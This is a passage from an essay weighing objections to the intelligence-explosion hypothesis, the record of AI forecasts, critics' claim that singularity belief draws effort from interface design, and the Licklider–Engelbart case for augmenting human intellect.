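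François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

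The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and objected to using it to draw conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky used a coin to explain the objection. Suppose someone estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about two in three. The method is useless in a world where past tosses don't help predict future ones, and the theorem counts all such worlds equally. In a world with regularities, the method works for a coin of any bias, whereas always answering "73%" works for only one kind of coin. Our world has regularities, so one method can be more general than another. An intelligence explosion doesn't require a mind that is good at every conceivable problem, which is what the theorem rules out.

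### Human level, speed and hard problems

Walsh questions why the explosion should begin around human level, as supporters often expect. Human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. People also differ in intelligence, so it is unclear whether a machine would have to surpass an average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Supporters answer that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this assumes what they are trying to prove, because nobody has shown that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start the explosion.

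Walsh is right that human level isn't a natural tipping point, but it could still be an economic one. People do AI research now, and a company with a machine that did the work equally well could make thousands of copies. If the machine were slightly worse, the company would still have to wait for people to do the hardest parts. Walsh accepts that there may be a tipping point somewhere, and it could plausibly come when a company no longer has to wait for people.

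Another objection, which he considers among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. By 2016, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but this had done nothing to improve deep learning itself, because people had made every improvement to the algorithms.

This evidence is now out of date. A speech recogniser could not work on its own algorithm because it could not write programs, but today's language models can write them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, and presents this as an example of AI speeding up its own development. The company also says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people. Walsh's distinction still matters, because writing more code is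 different from having better ideas about how machines should learn.

Walsh also borrowed Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog, remarking that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter similarly distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a mind and everything around it speed up together, nothing changes from the mind's point of view. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but it also waits longer, in its own time, for new information. A machine researcher that thought fifty times as fast as a person would experience a one-day training run as fifty days. Speed would therefore help it more with mathematics than with experiments.

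A dog is a poor comparison for a machine that already does research as well as a person, because such a machine has the abilities the dog lacks. The comparison is a better objection to people who expect faster chips alone to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold might make progress only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for their computers. Even that would mean fifty years of progress in one year.

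Some problems stay hard no matter how fast the computer is. Suppose a program has to try every combination of a set of items, so that each extra item doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve them in every case, however long it runs. Walsh concludes that even a superhuman intelligence would do badly at some kinds of problem.

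But people face the same limits, so these problems do not show that machines cannot far surpass them. In Go, for example, Hutter thinks the accessible universe probably doesn't contain enough matter to build a perfect player. Yet in 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play far better than any human by practicing against itself for three days. Hutter doubts that people are close to the upper limit of intelligence in general, though he admits he cannot rule it out.

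### Minds and their surroundings

Chollet mainly argued that people owe their intelligence to their bodies, upbringing and culture as well as their brains. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve great problems. It has taken a whole civilisation to develop AI, and Chollet concluded that no single AI could build a better one by itself, any more than a single person could.

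Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would apply to chimpanzees. They too depend on their surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but we can't infer from this what humans can do. All human brains are close to the same size and speed, so differences between people are weak evidence about a machine that might be far larger and faster. AlphaGo Zero is also evidence about the role of culture, because it surpassed human players without studying any of the vast store of recorded games and teaching they draw on.

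Go is an unusually favourable case, though. It has fixed rules and a reliable score, and a computer can simulate whole games quickly. A machine meant to run a hospital or improve a chip factory would have no simulator nearly as accurate.

Language models have since weakened Chollet's comparison with a child raised in the wild, because developers train them on a large share of what people have written. The models start with much of human culture, but they lack whatever people know from practice and have never written down. How much this matters depends on how long a machine would take to learn that knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine might need some experience but not thirty years of it, and that three days might be enough. This is logically fair, but he had no evidence on how long the important cases would take.

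Chollet also argued that civilisation already improves itself, since better tools help people make better tools, but that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially. He mostly agreed about recent science, but blamed its pace on bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hold back a single machine. This is one of the weaker parts of his reply, because he gave no evidence that bureaucracy is the main cause, and millions of copies of a machine working on the same project might have trouble coordinating too.

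### Brittle software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, based his objection in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) on the everyday experience of programmers. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, but saw software getting slower and more bloated as it used up the extra capacity. A program on his old laptop took about an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, on a far more powerful laptop, the indexing ran overnight.

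Lanier gave several causes. For many tasks, doubling the data more than doubles the work. Different parts of a computer improve at different rates, and his hard disks had grown in capacity faster than the connections that carried their data. Large programs accumulate old code that programmers are afraid to remove, and programmers in a hurry leave problems for the next person. He called the underlying weakness brittleness, because software "breaks before it bends". A mismatch that a person would hardly notice can stop a program completely.

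If this is the result of careless work, better programmers, possibly machines, could fix it. If it is part of the nature of software, a machine trying to redesign itself would face the same difficulties people do. Lanier suspected the second, though he admitted his support for it was partly metaphorical. He noticed that in both biology and computing, the parts that change quickly don't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, he doubted that a program running on top of an operating system would suddenly gain enough insight to rewrite it.

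Lanier complained that software demands perfection in a world that prefers statistics. Language models are statistical, and in this respect they differ from the software he described. They acquire their abilities in training instead of having programmers write them line by line, and they can usually follow an instruction that contains spelling mistakes. But they run on conventional software, and most of the code they write is conventional too.

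There is much better evidence on how much code AI writes than on how good that code is. Anthropic's eightfold increase shows that its engineers are producing a lot more code, but Lanier would expect more code to be harder to maintain. The increase would be evidence against his view only if the code also stayed easy to change.

A project at Google came closer to a test. In May 2026 the company claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Google had also not checked whether the agents copied existing programs, although small operating systems are a common student project with many public examples.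 They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

Even if everything Google claimed is true, the agents started from nothing and so avoided the old code that Lanier considered the main problem. A tougher test would be to give agents a large system that thousands of people have altered over twenty years, have them change it repeatedly, and see whether the later changes get easier or harder. Until someone does this and publishes the results, Lanier's question of whether brittleness comes from programmers or from software itself remains open.

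### Fast invention and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter, named it after their 2025 essay. They compare AI to electricity and argue that it will change society gradually even if its abilities improve quickly, because a new ability has little effect until people put it to use. They do not predict that progress will stop.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as an editor that helps people write code. Individuals begin to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps of their own, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can be extremely slow. Air traffic controllers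 still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious.

The two authors restated their argument in September 2025 in a guide to AI as Normal Technology. They used ChatGPT to illustrate the gap between a model and a useful product. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Their use rose dramatically after a product change in which GPT-5 began choosing automatically between a quick answer and a longer one.

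This explains well why AI might transform hospitals and law firms slowly. It is less convincing as an argument against an intelligence explosion, because the companies that develop AI can use it first. Anthropic can give its own engineers a better model before any hospital changes its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar exception for misuse, noting in 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

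Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rely on a separate claim about self-improvement. They hold that some obstacles to both building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They also think researchers are nowhere near a fully self-improving system. If they are right about the outside obstacles, the self-improvement loop would slow down even inside an AI company, but the guide mostly asserts this without demonstrating it. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 article in the Interconnects newsletter, takes a middle position, accepting that self-improvement is real but denying that it leads to a sudden takeoff.

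Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think a good team of forecasters with simple software is already close to the best anyone could do with the available information. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate political forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people have improved far beyond those origins by using tools, which now include AI. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and trained people with good software, rather than unaided people. An AI that won arguments or raised money for charity would not necessarily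 disprove the persuasion prediction, because people can be persuaded in these ways without acting against their own interests.

### The record of dated forecasts

People have been predicting human-level machines for more than sixty years, and many of their dates have passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good had thought probable. In 2000 Lanier reported that some of his colleagues expected machines to overwhelm humanity around 2020.

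The best-known failed forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed. Vinge's forecast is still open, because his range of dates runs to 2030.

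Sceptics have been wrong too. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed the chess programs of the time. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. Dreyfus protested that he had only described what existing programs could do, not what future ones could do. But he had also argued that good players see at once where to look on the board, and that programs could not match them by working through one move after another. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by working through around 200 million positions a second.

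Expert panels have also underestimated recent progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average the experts gave it about a 9% chance and the superforecasters about 2%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

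*Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI experts. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This judgement has not yet been proved right or wrong. Even if AGI arrives soon, people may disagree about whether it came from an approach that existed in early 2025.

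A missed date is evidence against the method used to choose it, but much weaker evidence that the event will never happen. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Their prediction came true almost thirty years after that deadline. Collections of failed forecasts are also a biased sample, because people remember the boldest predictions and forget the cautious ones.

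The passing of time without superhuman AI can settle little about whether or when it will arrive. Suppose someone in 1960 gave it a one-in-six chance of arriving in each of the next five twenty-year periods and a one-in-six chance of never arriving. By 2020, three of those periods had passed without it, so each of the three remaining possibilities had a one-in-three chance. The chance that it would never arrive had doubled, but so had the chance that it would arrive between 2020 and 2040.

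The record may be more useful for showing which kinds of forecast tend to succeed. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about superintelligence, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. They found that his predictions about its effects on society mostly went in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this. He extrapolated over five years in which people still did nearly all the research, so his success gives limited support to forecasts of what would happen after machines took over that research.

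## The charge that the forecast draws effort away from interface design

A forecast can do harm before anyone knows whether it is true if it changes how believers work now. Jaron Lanier made this complaint in 2000, in the same essay where he called software brittle. Other critics have since made similar complaints, though not all about the same neglected work.

### Lanier's pragmatic objection

Lanier called six beliefs he found among his colleagues "cybernetic totalism." They thought that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are only such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. They also thought that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture, and that faster hardware would make software better as well as faster. The sixth belief was the forecast itself, that computers would soon transform life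 and matter and leave humanity behind.

Lanier's complaint about design comes under the second belief, because he thought every version of the forecast depends on artificial intelligence. Before computers can design their successors, somebody has to write the program that starts the process, and in 2000 he saw no evidence that people could write it. Believers therefore hoped that computers would somehow become intelligent on their own. Meanwhile, he wrote, they lived "with their heads in the future" and accepted obvious flaws in the software they had. He called this his primary objection and described it as pragmatic, since it concerns how the belief affects software now. A believer could answer that a few years of bad software would matter little if superhuman machines are close.

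Lanier then argued that when a judge in the Turing test cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become more like a person or the judge may have become less intelligent, and the result alone does not show which. He thought people make themselves less intelligent whenever they put up with a stupid program.

Lanier's main example was credit ratings. American lenders rate borrowers with programs that he considered pathetically simple. People who know what raises their ratings take out loans they do not need, and Lanier wrote that they make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart.

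The example shows that people adapt to software, but it is weak evidence that they do so because they believe in AI. A borrower looks after her credit rating because the bank requires a good one, and she would do so even if she agreed with Lanier about the program. Students adapt to human examiners in the same way.

His other example was the features in Microsoft Word and PowerPoint that guess what the user meant to type. Almost everyone he asked hated them, and no Microsoft engineer he met could turn them off completely on his computer. He claimed that belief in AI directly explains such features.

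A Word developer gave a different explanation in Microsoft's *Let Word Do It*. From reading many complaints in online newsgroups and talking to members of a customer council, he noticed that people who cursed Word had usually used another word processor before it. People without that experience tended to find its automatic features very helpful. He argued that no default setting can please everyone, so his team chose the ones that would satisfy most users. If he was right, Lanier's acquaintances in the computer industry were an unusual sample. But the developer's evidence was informal too, and he was defending his own product.

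Neither man measured whether the features helped, although an HCI researcher could do so quite easily. Suppose a feature saves the user 2 seconds when it guesses right, but the user needs 30 seconds to work out what happened and undo it when it guesses wrong. If one guess in ten is wrong, ten guesses save 18 seconds and waste 30, so the feature slows the user down. If one in twenty is wrong, twenty guesses save 38 seconds and waste 30, so it helps. A researcher could find the error rate by watching people type.

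### How users make a program look smart

In *Agents of Alienation*, an essay from the mid-1990s, Lanier had already attacked interface agents, programs that act for users by guessing what they want. He thought people diminish themselves by using such programs. They first defer to the program because they have heard that it is smart. They start to think of it as a person, and then of themselves as something like a computer. Eventually they limit what they do to what the program can represent. He invited readers to watch owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, contort themselves to take simple notes and concentrate on tasks that fit its database, such as "Call Mom!"

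On this account, whether a program is an agent depends on its user. People who can see and edit the profile that a program keeps of them are using a tool, but if its designers hide the profile, people can only treat the program as a quirky person, even if its abilities are the same. Lanier accepted that an editable agent would satisfy him, though he thought it would no longer be an agent.

He also thought agents tempted lazy programmers, because a good interface for finding and filtering a mass of information is much harder to write than an agent. He called making interfaces that empower people "the true work of the information age", and gave the Macintosh as a prime example. Other computers could do everything it did, but the Macintosh made those capabilities clear to users. However, Apple sold both the Macintosh and the Newton, so at least one company pursued agents without giving up on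 interfaces.

### From word processors to language models

Lanier connected the singularity with design more directly in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an extract from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*. He compared it to the Rapture, when some American evangelicals believe heaven will call the virtuous away just before the world's last days. People who think the Rapture is imminent may not give priority to the problems of this life. In the same way, he wrote, people who expect the singularity soon "might cease to design technology to serve humans" and prepare for it instead.

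Lanier wrote only that designers might do this, and he named none who had. His example was again Word, which sometimes wrongly treated what the user was typing as the start of an outline. He attributed such features to friends at Microsoft, and suggested that the features express their designers' belief that the distinction between people and computers is starting to dissolve. This is somewhat better evidence than he gave in 2000, because he knew the people involved. But a designer may think a computer can guess people's intentions without expecting an intelligence explosion, or even having heard of one.

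Lanier added that no living person could verify the singularity, because it would involve people dying or continuing as software, whereas anyone can see whether technology is working well. This objection applies only to some versions of the forecast. If AI companies began to make years of progress in months, many living people could observe it.

Lanier also complained that news stories about AI encourage people to think of machines as fellow creatures instead of tools (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *The First Church of Robotics*). He applied this view to language models in "There Is No A.I.", a 2023 *New Yorker* article. He wanted people to see the models as a new kind of collaboration among everyone whose writing and pictures were used to train them. He thought people who imagine a creature are likely to manage the technology badly. He proposed "data dignity", under which developers would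 trace a model's output to the people whose work influenced it most, so that those people could receive credit or payment. In 2010, Scientific American's *The Wisdom of the Hive* reported a similar proposal from Lanier for a universal system of small payments for online content, overseen by a government.

By 2023 some of the original argument was out of date. Lanier had written in 2000 that AI researchers kept producing poorly designed software under new names, but many people now find language models useful. His advice to treat AI as a tool does not depend on the software being bad, but it becomes harder to follow as the software does more of the work by itself.

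### What Kurzweil answered

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied to the manifesto at length. He said Lanier had "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for the outlook of people so immersed in present difficulties that they miss the long-term trend. In 1985, for example, many biochemists doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it.

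Kurzweil's reply deals mainly with the claims that software is brittle and slow. He pointed out that the complex programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care hardly ever break down. He invited anyone who missed the quick interfaces of the past to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. In his view, delays persisted because users kept demanding more functions. He added that $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985, while $50 bought a more accurate one with a 100,000-word vocabulary by 2001.

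Kurzweil conceded part of Lanier's case when he estimated, after forty years of writing software, that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He put the doubling time for the price-performance of processors at about one year, so in six years hardware would improve 64-fold while programmers became only twice as productive. He expected researchers to learn the methods of intelligence by studying the brain in detail, so he did not rely on programmers to close the gap.

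Kurzweil objected that the annual Turing test contest Lanier had mentioned restricts conversation to narrow subjects, so no machine had yet passed the test Turing described. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the contest proves something, but Lanier was writing about people who lower their standards in everyday life, and the contest's rules have no bearing on that.

Kurzweil didn't discuss credit ratings, Word's guesses, or whether belief in AI leads programmers to tolerate flaws. He dismissed many of Lanier's arguments as "mentally filed anecdotes and engineering frustrations", which is fair, though he picked his own examples too. He could have offered himself as a counterexample, since he is the best-known believer in the singularity and has spent much of his career making computers easier to use. In 1976 he introduced a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, and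 he later developed speech recognition software.

### Two designers argue about agents

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether software should act on its own estimate of what a person wants. Lanier regarded this idea as part of the same system of belief as the singularity, but Shneiderman and Maes treated it as a practical question of design. Shneiderman headed the HCI laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Maes led a group at the MIT Media Laboratory that built software agents. They held the debate at two user interface conferences in early 1997.

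Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, and he showed how people could use it to explore large amounts of data. His laboratory's FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and the display responded within a tenth of a second. When fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared.

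A similar display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Many cases had taken much longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. The researchers first took some odd lines in the display for a bug, but when they clicked on the dots, they found that these youths all came from one county, on one day, with the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice. He also argued that people want control and a sense of accomplishment, as summarised by ACM (1997), the computing society behind the second conference.

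Maes argued that people's situation had changed so much that they could no longer do everything themselves and had to delegate. Twenty years earlier, a typical user was a professional who had personally put every file on the computer, and nothing moved unless the user moved it. By 1997 the World Wide Web had connected ordinary people, many untrained, to a vast collection of information that changed every day. Her group's Kasbah system, for instance, let the owner of a second-hand CD give an agent an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and two months to find a buyer, and the agent would do the haggling.

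Maes had already debated agents with Lanier on the website HotWired, and she answered him by name in 1997. She accepted that agents make their users dumb to some extent, just as people who pay a mechanic never learn to repair their cars, but she didn't mind, since she wanted to spend her time learning other things. This is a good answer to the worry about lost skills, but it doesn't address Lanier's deeper worry. He thought that software which models its users changes how they see themselves, whereas a mechanic doesn't gradually change what the owner wants from a car.

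By the end, the two designers agreed on much. Maes said that an agent needs a good direct-manipulation interface beside it, and that users must be able to understand the agent and take back control. Shneiderman said he might have written her closing slide himself. He did not object to software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, provided the driver can still predict what the car will do. Maes thought most of the remaining disagreement came from their choice of problems. Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were members of the public for whom a bad suggestion did little harm.

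Shneiderman still objected to calling software intelligent, because he thought the word leads designers to neglect the interface. An AI researcher had told him that thirty years of work on automated planning had largely gone to waste for this reason. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. These stories come closer than anything in Lanier's essays to showing that attention was drawn away from interfaces, although one is hearsay and the other concerns a single conference. Maes replied that the field was maturing and that its researchers had begun to take interface problems seriously.

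Some of Shneiderman's own judgements have not lasted. He said in 1997 that natural-language interaction had not succeeded and that direct manipulation had outlasted it. Typed conversation is now the usual way to use a language model.

### Automation with control

Shneiderman later worked out how people could have both automation and control, first in articles and then in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022). Engineers had often placed systems on a single scale, with full human control at one end and full automation at the other, so that any gain in automation meant a loss of control. Shneiderman replaced it with two independent scales, one for control and one for automation. A piano gives its player a lot of control with almost no automation. An airbag is highly automatic and gives the driver no control, because it must act before anyone could decide. A phone camera scores high on both, since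 it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and chooses the moment.

Shneiderman had already seen what could go wrong with an older camera that had no preview. During the second debate in 1997, Maes suggested that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. An audience member was taking pictures with it at the time, and most came out blurred because he did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, and suggested that the manufacturer might share the blame for not providing proper feedback. A preview provides that feedback, which gives the photographer more control without making the camera less automatic.

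These examples show that automation and control can go together, but not that they always will. A person who cannot judge whether a machine's answer is right gains little from a button for rejecting it. Where Shneiderman's combination of automation and control does work, the goals of people who build more capable machines and people who design interfaces don't inherently conflict, though the two groups may still have to compete for the same budget.

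### Other kinds of neglected work

In *Forget the Singularity* (2019), Pilling and Coulton, two design researchers at Lancaster University, made the charge on behalf of people whom everyday machine learning treats unfairly. They called the singularity arguably "the biggest geek myth of our time" and blamed films and Silicon Valley celebrities for spreading it. Meanwhile, they argued, programs that learn from prejudiced data were already influencing decisions about loans and parole. They cited software for predicting whether American defendants would reoffend, which was twice as likely to wrongly mark a defendant as high-risk if the defendant was black. They also cited Nikon's camera software, which wrongly detected blinking in pictures of Asian people.

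The authors chose the harms well, but their evidence of distraction is mostly a history of robots in films. They wrote that the flaws of AI go largely unnoticed, even though they took several examples from press reports. They also did not think that more of the usual design work would solve the problem. They noted that the makers of many biased systems claim to have followed human-centred design, and they wanted a new approach in which designers think more about algorithms.

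Lanier had counted the philosopher Daniel Dennett among his opponents and wondered what Dennett thought of the singularity. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett called the alarms about it a distraction. He was more worried that people are giving up control of their affairs to artificial agents that cannot think. Each step makes sense at the time, as when someone uses a calculator for a long sum, so people easily miss how much control they have given up.

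In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Algorithms vs Interactions* (2024), Nolwenn Maudet, who teaches interaction design at the University of Strasbourg, described AI as taking revenge on design. She believes AI's promoters want machines to anticipate people's wishes, so they regard every choice a user must make as a failure of prediction. Designers who accept this goal remove settings and options, so each user of Instagram or TikTok sees different content through the same interface. When critics say that music recommendation systems trap listeners in what they already like, engineers respond by adjusting the mix, perhaps to 60% familiar and 40% new. Maudet's alternative is that a designer could offer both options and let the listener choose.

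Maudet claimed outright that the money and talk surrounding AI draw effort away from interfaces. Her main evidence is that interfaces became more uniform during the same decade in which AI returned to favour. For earlier decades, she relied on Grudin's history of funding. The timing fits her explanation, but it also fits others, some of which she mentioned. For example, designers now rely on libraries of ready-made components, and companies keep design teams apart from the people who work on algorithms. She also argued that YouTube's recommendations owe much of their success to where the interface displays them. If so, companies that invest in AI have a good reason to invest in design as well.

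Writing on Noahpinion in 2026, Noah Smith complained that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco or read in technology blogs centred on an intelligence explosion. He had come to doubt that this was the right subject, because he thought people could do little to prevent an explosion or make one safe, and because he expected steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, with or without an explosion. Even steady progress can have sudden effects, because companies tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes worth the cost, as they did with electricity. Neither of his reasons concerns interfaces, so someone could agree with him and still think that interface design gets enough attention.

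### What the critics argue and what they assume

The charge that the singularity hypothesis distracts from interface design holds only if the hypothesis draws effort away from design and that effort would be more valuable there. The critics mostly argue that interface design is valuable.

| Critic | Neglected work | Case for displacement | Case for greater worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier | Good software now | Assumed from examples of bad software | Argued from the effects on users |
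| Shneiderman | Interfaces that people can predict and control | Two anecdotes | Argued from working programs |
| Pilling and Coulton | Correcting biased machine learning | Assumed from films and media coverage | Argued from cases of harm |
| Maudet, for the Institute of Network Cultures | Varied, adjustable interfaces | Argued from timing and funding history | Argued from examples |
| Smith, on Noahpinion | Debate about steady progress | His impression of what people discuss | Argued from the limits of policy |

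Their arguments about worth are often good, but most of them show that the neglected work is valuable without estimating the value of what people did instead. If an intelligence explosion is at all likely, preparing for one might be worth a great deal. Smith comes closest to addressing this by arguing that most of the preparation would achieve little even if the explosion came.

Suppose a software company moves five designers from improving a hospital's prescription screen to building an assistant that fills in the screen automatically. This takes effort away from interface design. If the improved screen would have saved each nurse ten minutes a day and the assistant saves twenty with no extra mistakes, the hospital is still better off. If the assistant also lets through more wrong doses, the critics may be right. But if the company instead hires five new people to build the assistant, with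 money that investors would never have spent on a screen, it takes no effort away from improving the screen.

The critics also need to show that the singularity hypothesis influenced the decision. In the example, the managers may have moved the designers because customers asked for an assistant. Lanier and Maudet mostly write about belief in AI, which is far more common than belief in an intelligence explosion. Evidence that AI products draw designers away from other work would support a complaint about the AI business, but it would not show that the forecast was responsible.

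Lanier's version is particularly hard to test because it could be true even if no money or staff moved. A team could keep the same budget but become more tolerant of flaws, and the change would not show up in a company's accounts. Still, if belief in AI causes bad design, programmers who hold the belief should produce software that people find harder to use than that of equally skilled programmers who don't. A researcher could give both groups the same task and test the results on users. Lanier offered examples from his own experience but no measurements of this kind.

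## The case for extending human intelligence through better interfaces

Some pioneers of interactive computing thought better interfaces would lead to superhuman intelligence. They proposed augmentation, which means using computers to extend what people can think and do instead of building machines that think in their place. On this view, a person working with a good enough computer already forms a more intelligent system than a person alone. Someone who accepts this can take greater-than-human intelligence seriously while designing better interfaces, though critics who call the singularity hypothesis a distraction treat the two as rival goals.

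### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist Licklider could find no study of how scientists and engineers spend their thinking time, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept an informal record of his own working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of the time he had counted as thinking on getting into a position to think. He looked for information, did calculations, plotted graphs, and taught an assistant to plot them.

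He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical labour was manageable rather than whether he was clever enough to do it.

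This is a sample of one, and Licklider said he hoped it was not typical. But if the figure is roughly right, a computer that did the clerical work ten times as fast as he did would have made him about 4.3 times as fast overall. One that did it instantly would have made him about 6.7 times as fast. He could not have gone faster than that unless the computer also helped with the thinking, which took the other 15% of his time.

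Licklider also wanted computers to help people work through problems by trial and error, pointing out flaws in their reasoning as they went. In 1960, computers could solve only problems that someone had fully worked out in advance. He gave the example of a commander who spends a day explaining his problem to a programmer, then waits until the following week for a computation that takes 47 seconds. By then he has lost the battle. Licklider called the partnership he wanted symbiosis, comparing it to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot reproduce without each other.

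Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, think of hypotheses, judge the results, and deal with rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. They would also recognise patterns and make diagnoses where they could, but he expected them to have a clearly secondary role there.

That last expectation has held up poorly, since computers now recognise many kinds of pattern very well. Licklider also observed that people give computers a list of steps but give one another goals. He expected computers to work out their own steps eventually, and today's AI agents do. Computers now do much of the work he assigned to people, although people still choose most of the goals.

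Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most tasks, and he preferred to concede the distant future to them rather than argue with AI enthusiasts. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider figured that left about 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. He said the 15 years might turn out to be 10 or 500, but they should be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind."

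Counting from 1965, Licklider's range puts the date when machines take over somewhere between 1975 and 2465. Grudin called this breathtaking uncertainty, and it is almost useless as a forecast. It is a much better argument for developing interfaces, because five years of development that bring at least ten years of use may well be worthwhile whenever the machines take over.

### Engelbart's larger system

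Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that people solve hard problems by combining their natural abilities with tools, language, methods and training. He treated the person and these four aids as one system, which engineers could study and redesign as a whole.

Long multiplication is a simple example. Few people can multiply 4,726 by 389 in their heads, but most adults can do it with a pencil (a tool), Arabic numerals (a language), the procedure they learned at school (a method), and enough practice (training). If any one of these were missing, most would fail. A person with a pencil who knew only Roman numerals would find the calculation extremely hard.

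Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his project because he wasn't trying to increase people's native intelligence. He accepted it after deciding that the intelligence belonged to the whole system. On his account, a person with a pencil, numerals, a method and schooling is a more intelligent system than the person alone, even though the pencil does not make the person more intelligent.

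He also argued that a small improvement in one part can change all the others. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader. When the writer passed the reader over a printed line, the machine would type the line again, so writers could build new drafts from pieces of old ones. Since rearranging would take so little effort, they could put down their thoughts in any order and organise them later, and they could keep track of more complicated arguments. Word processors have since made copying and pasting ordinary, and many people now write this way.

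To explore how far writing tools affect thought, Engelbart fastened a pencil to a brick, since making writing harder was simpler than making it easier. He compared the results with typing and ordinary handwriting. The brick made writing slower and less precise, anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and copying a passage twice tired the hand. Engelbart suggested that a civilisation with nothing better than brick pencils would have kept different records, organised its commerce and government differently, and developed different ideas, because few people would have bothered to write out a long argument.

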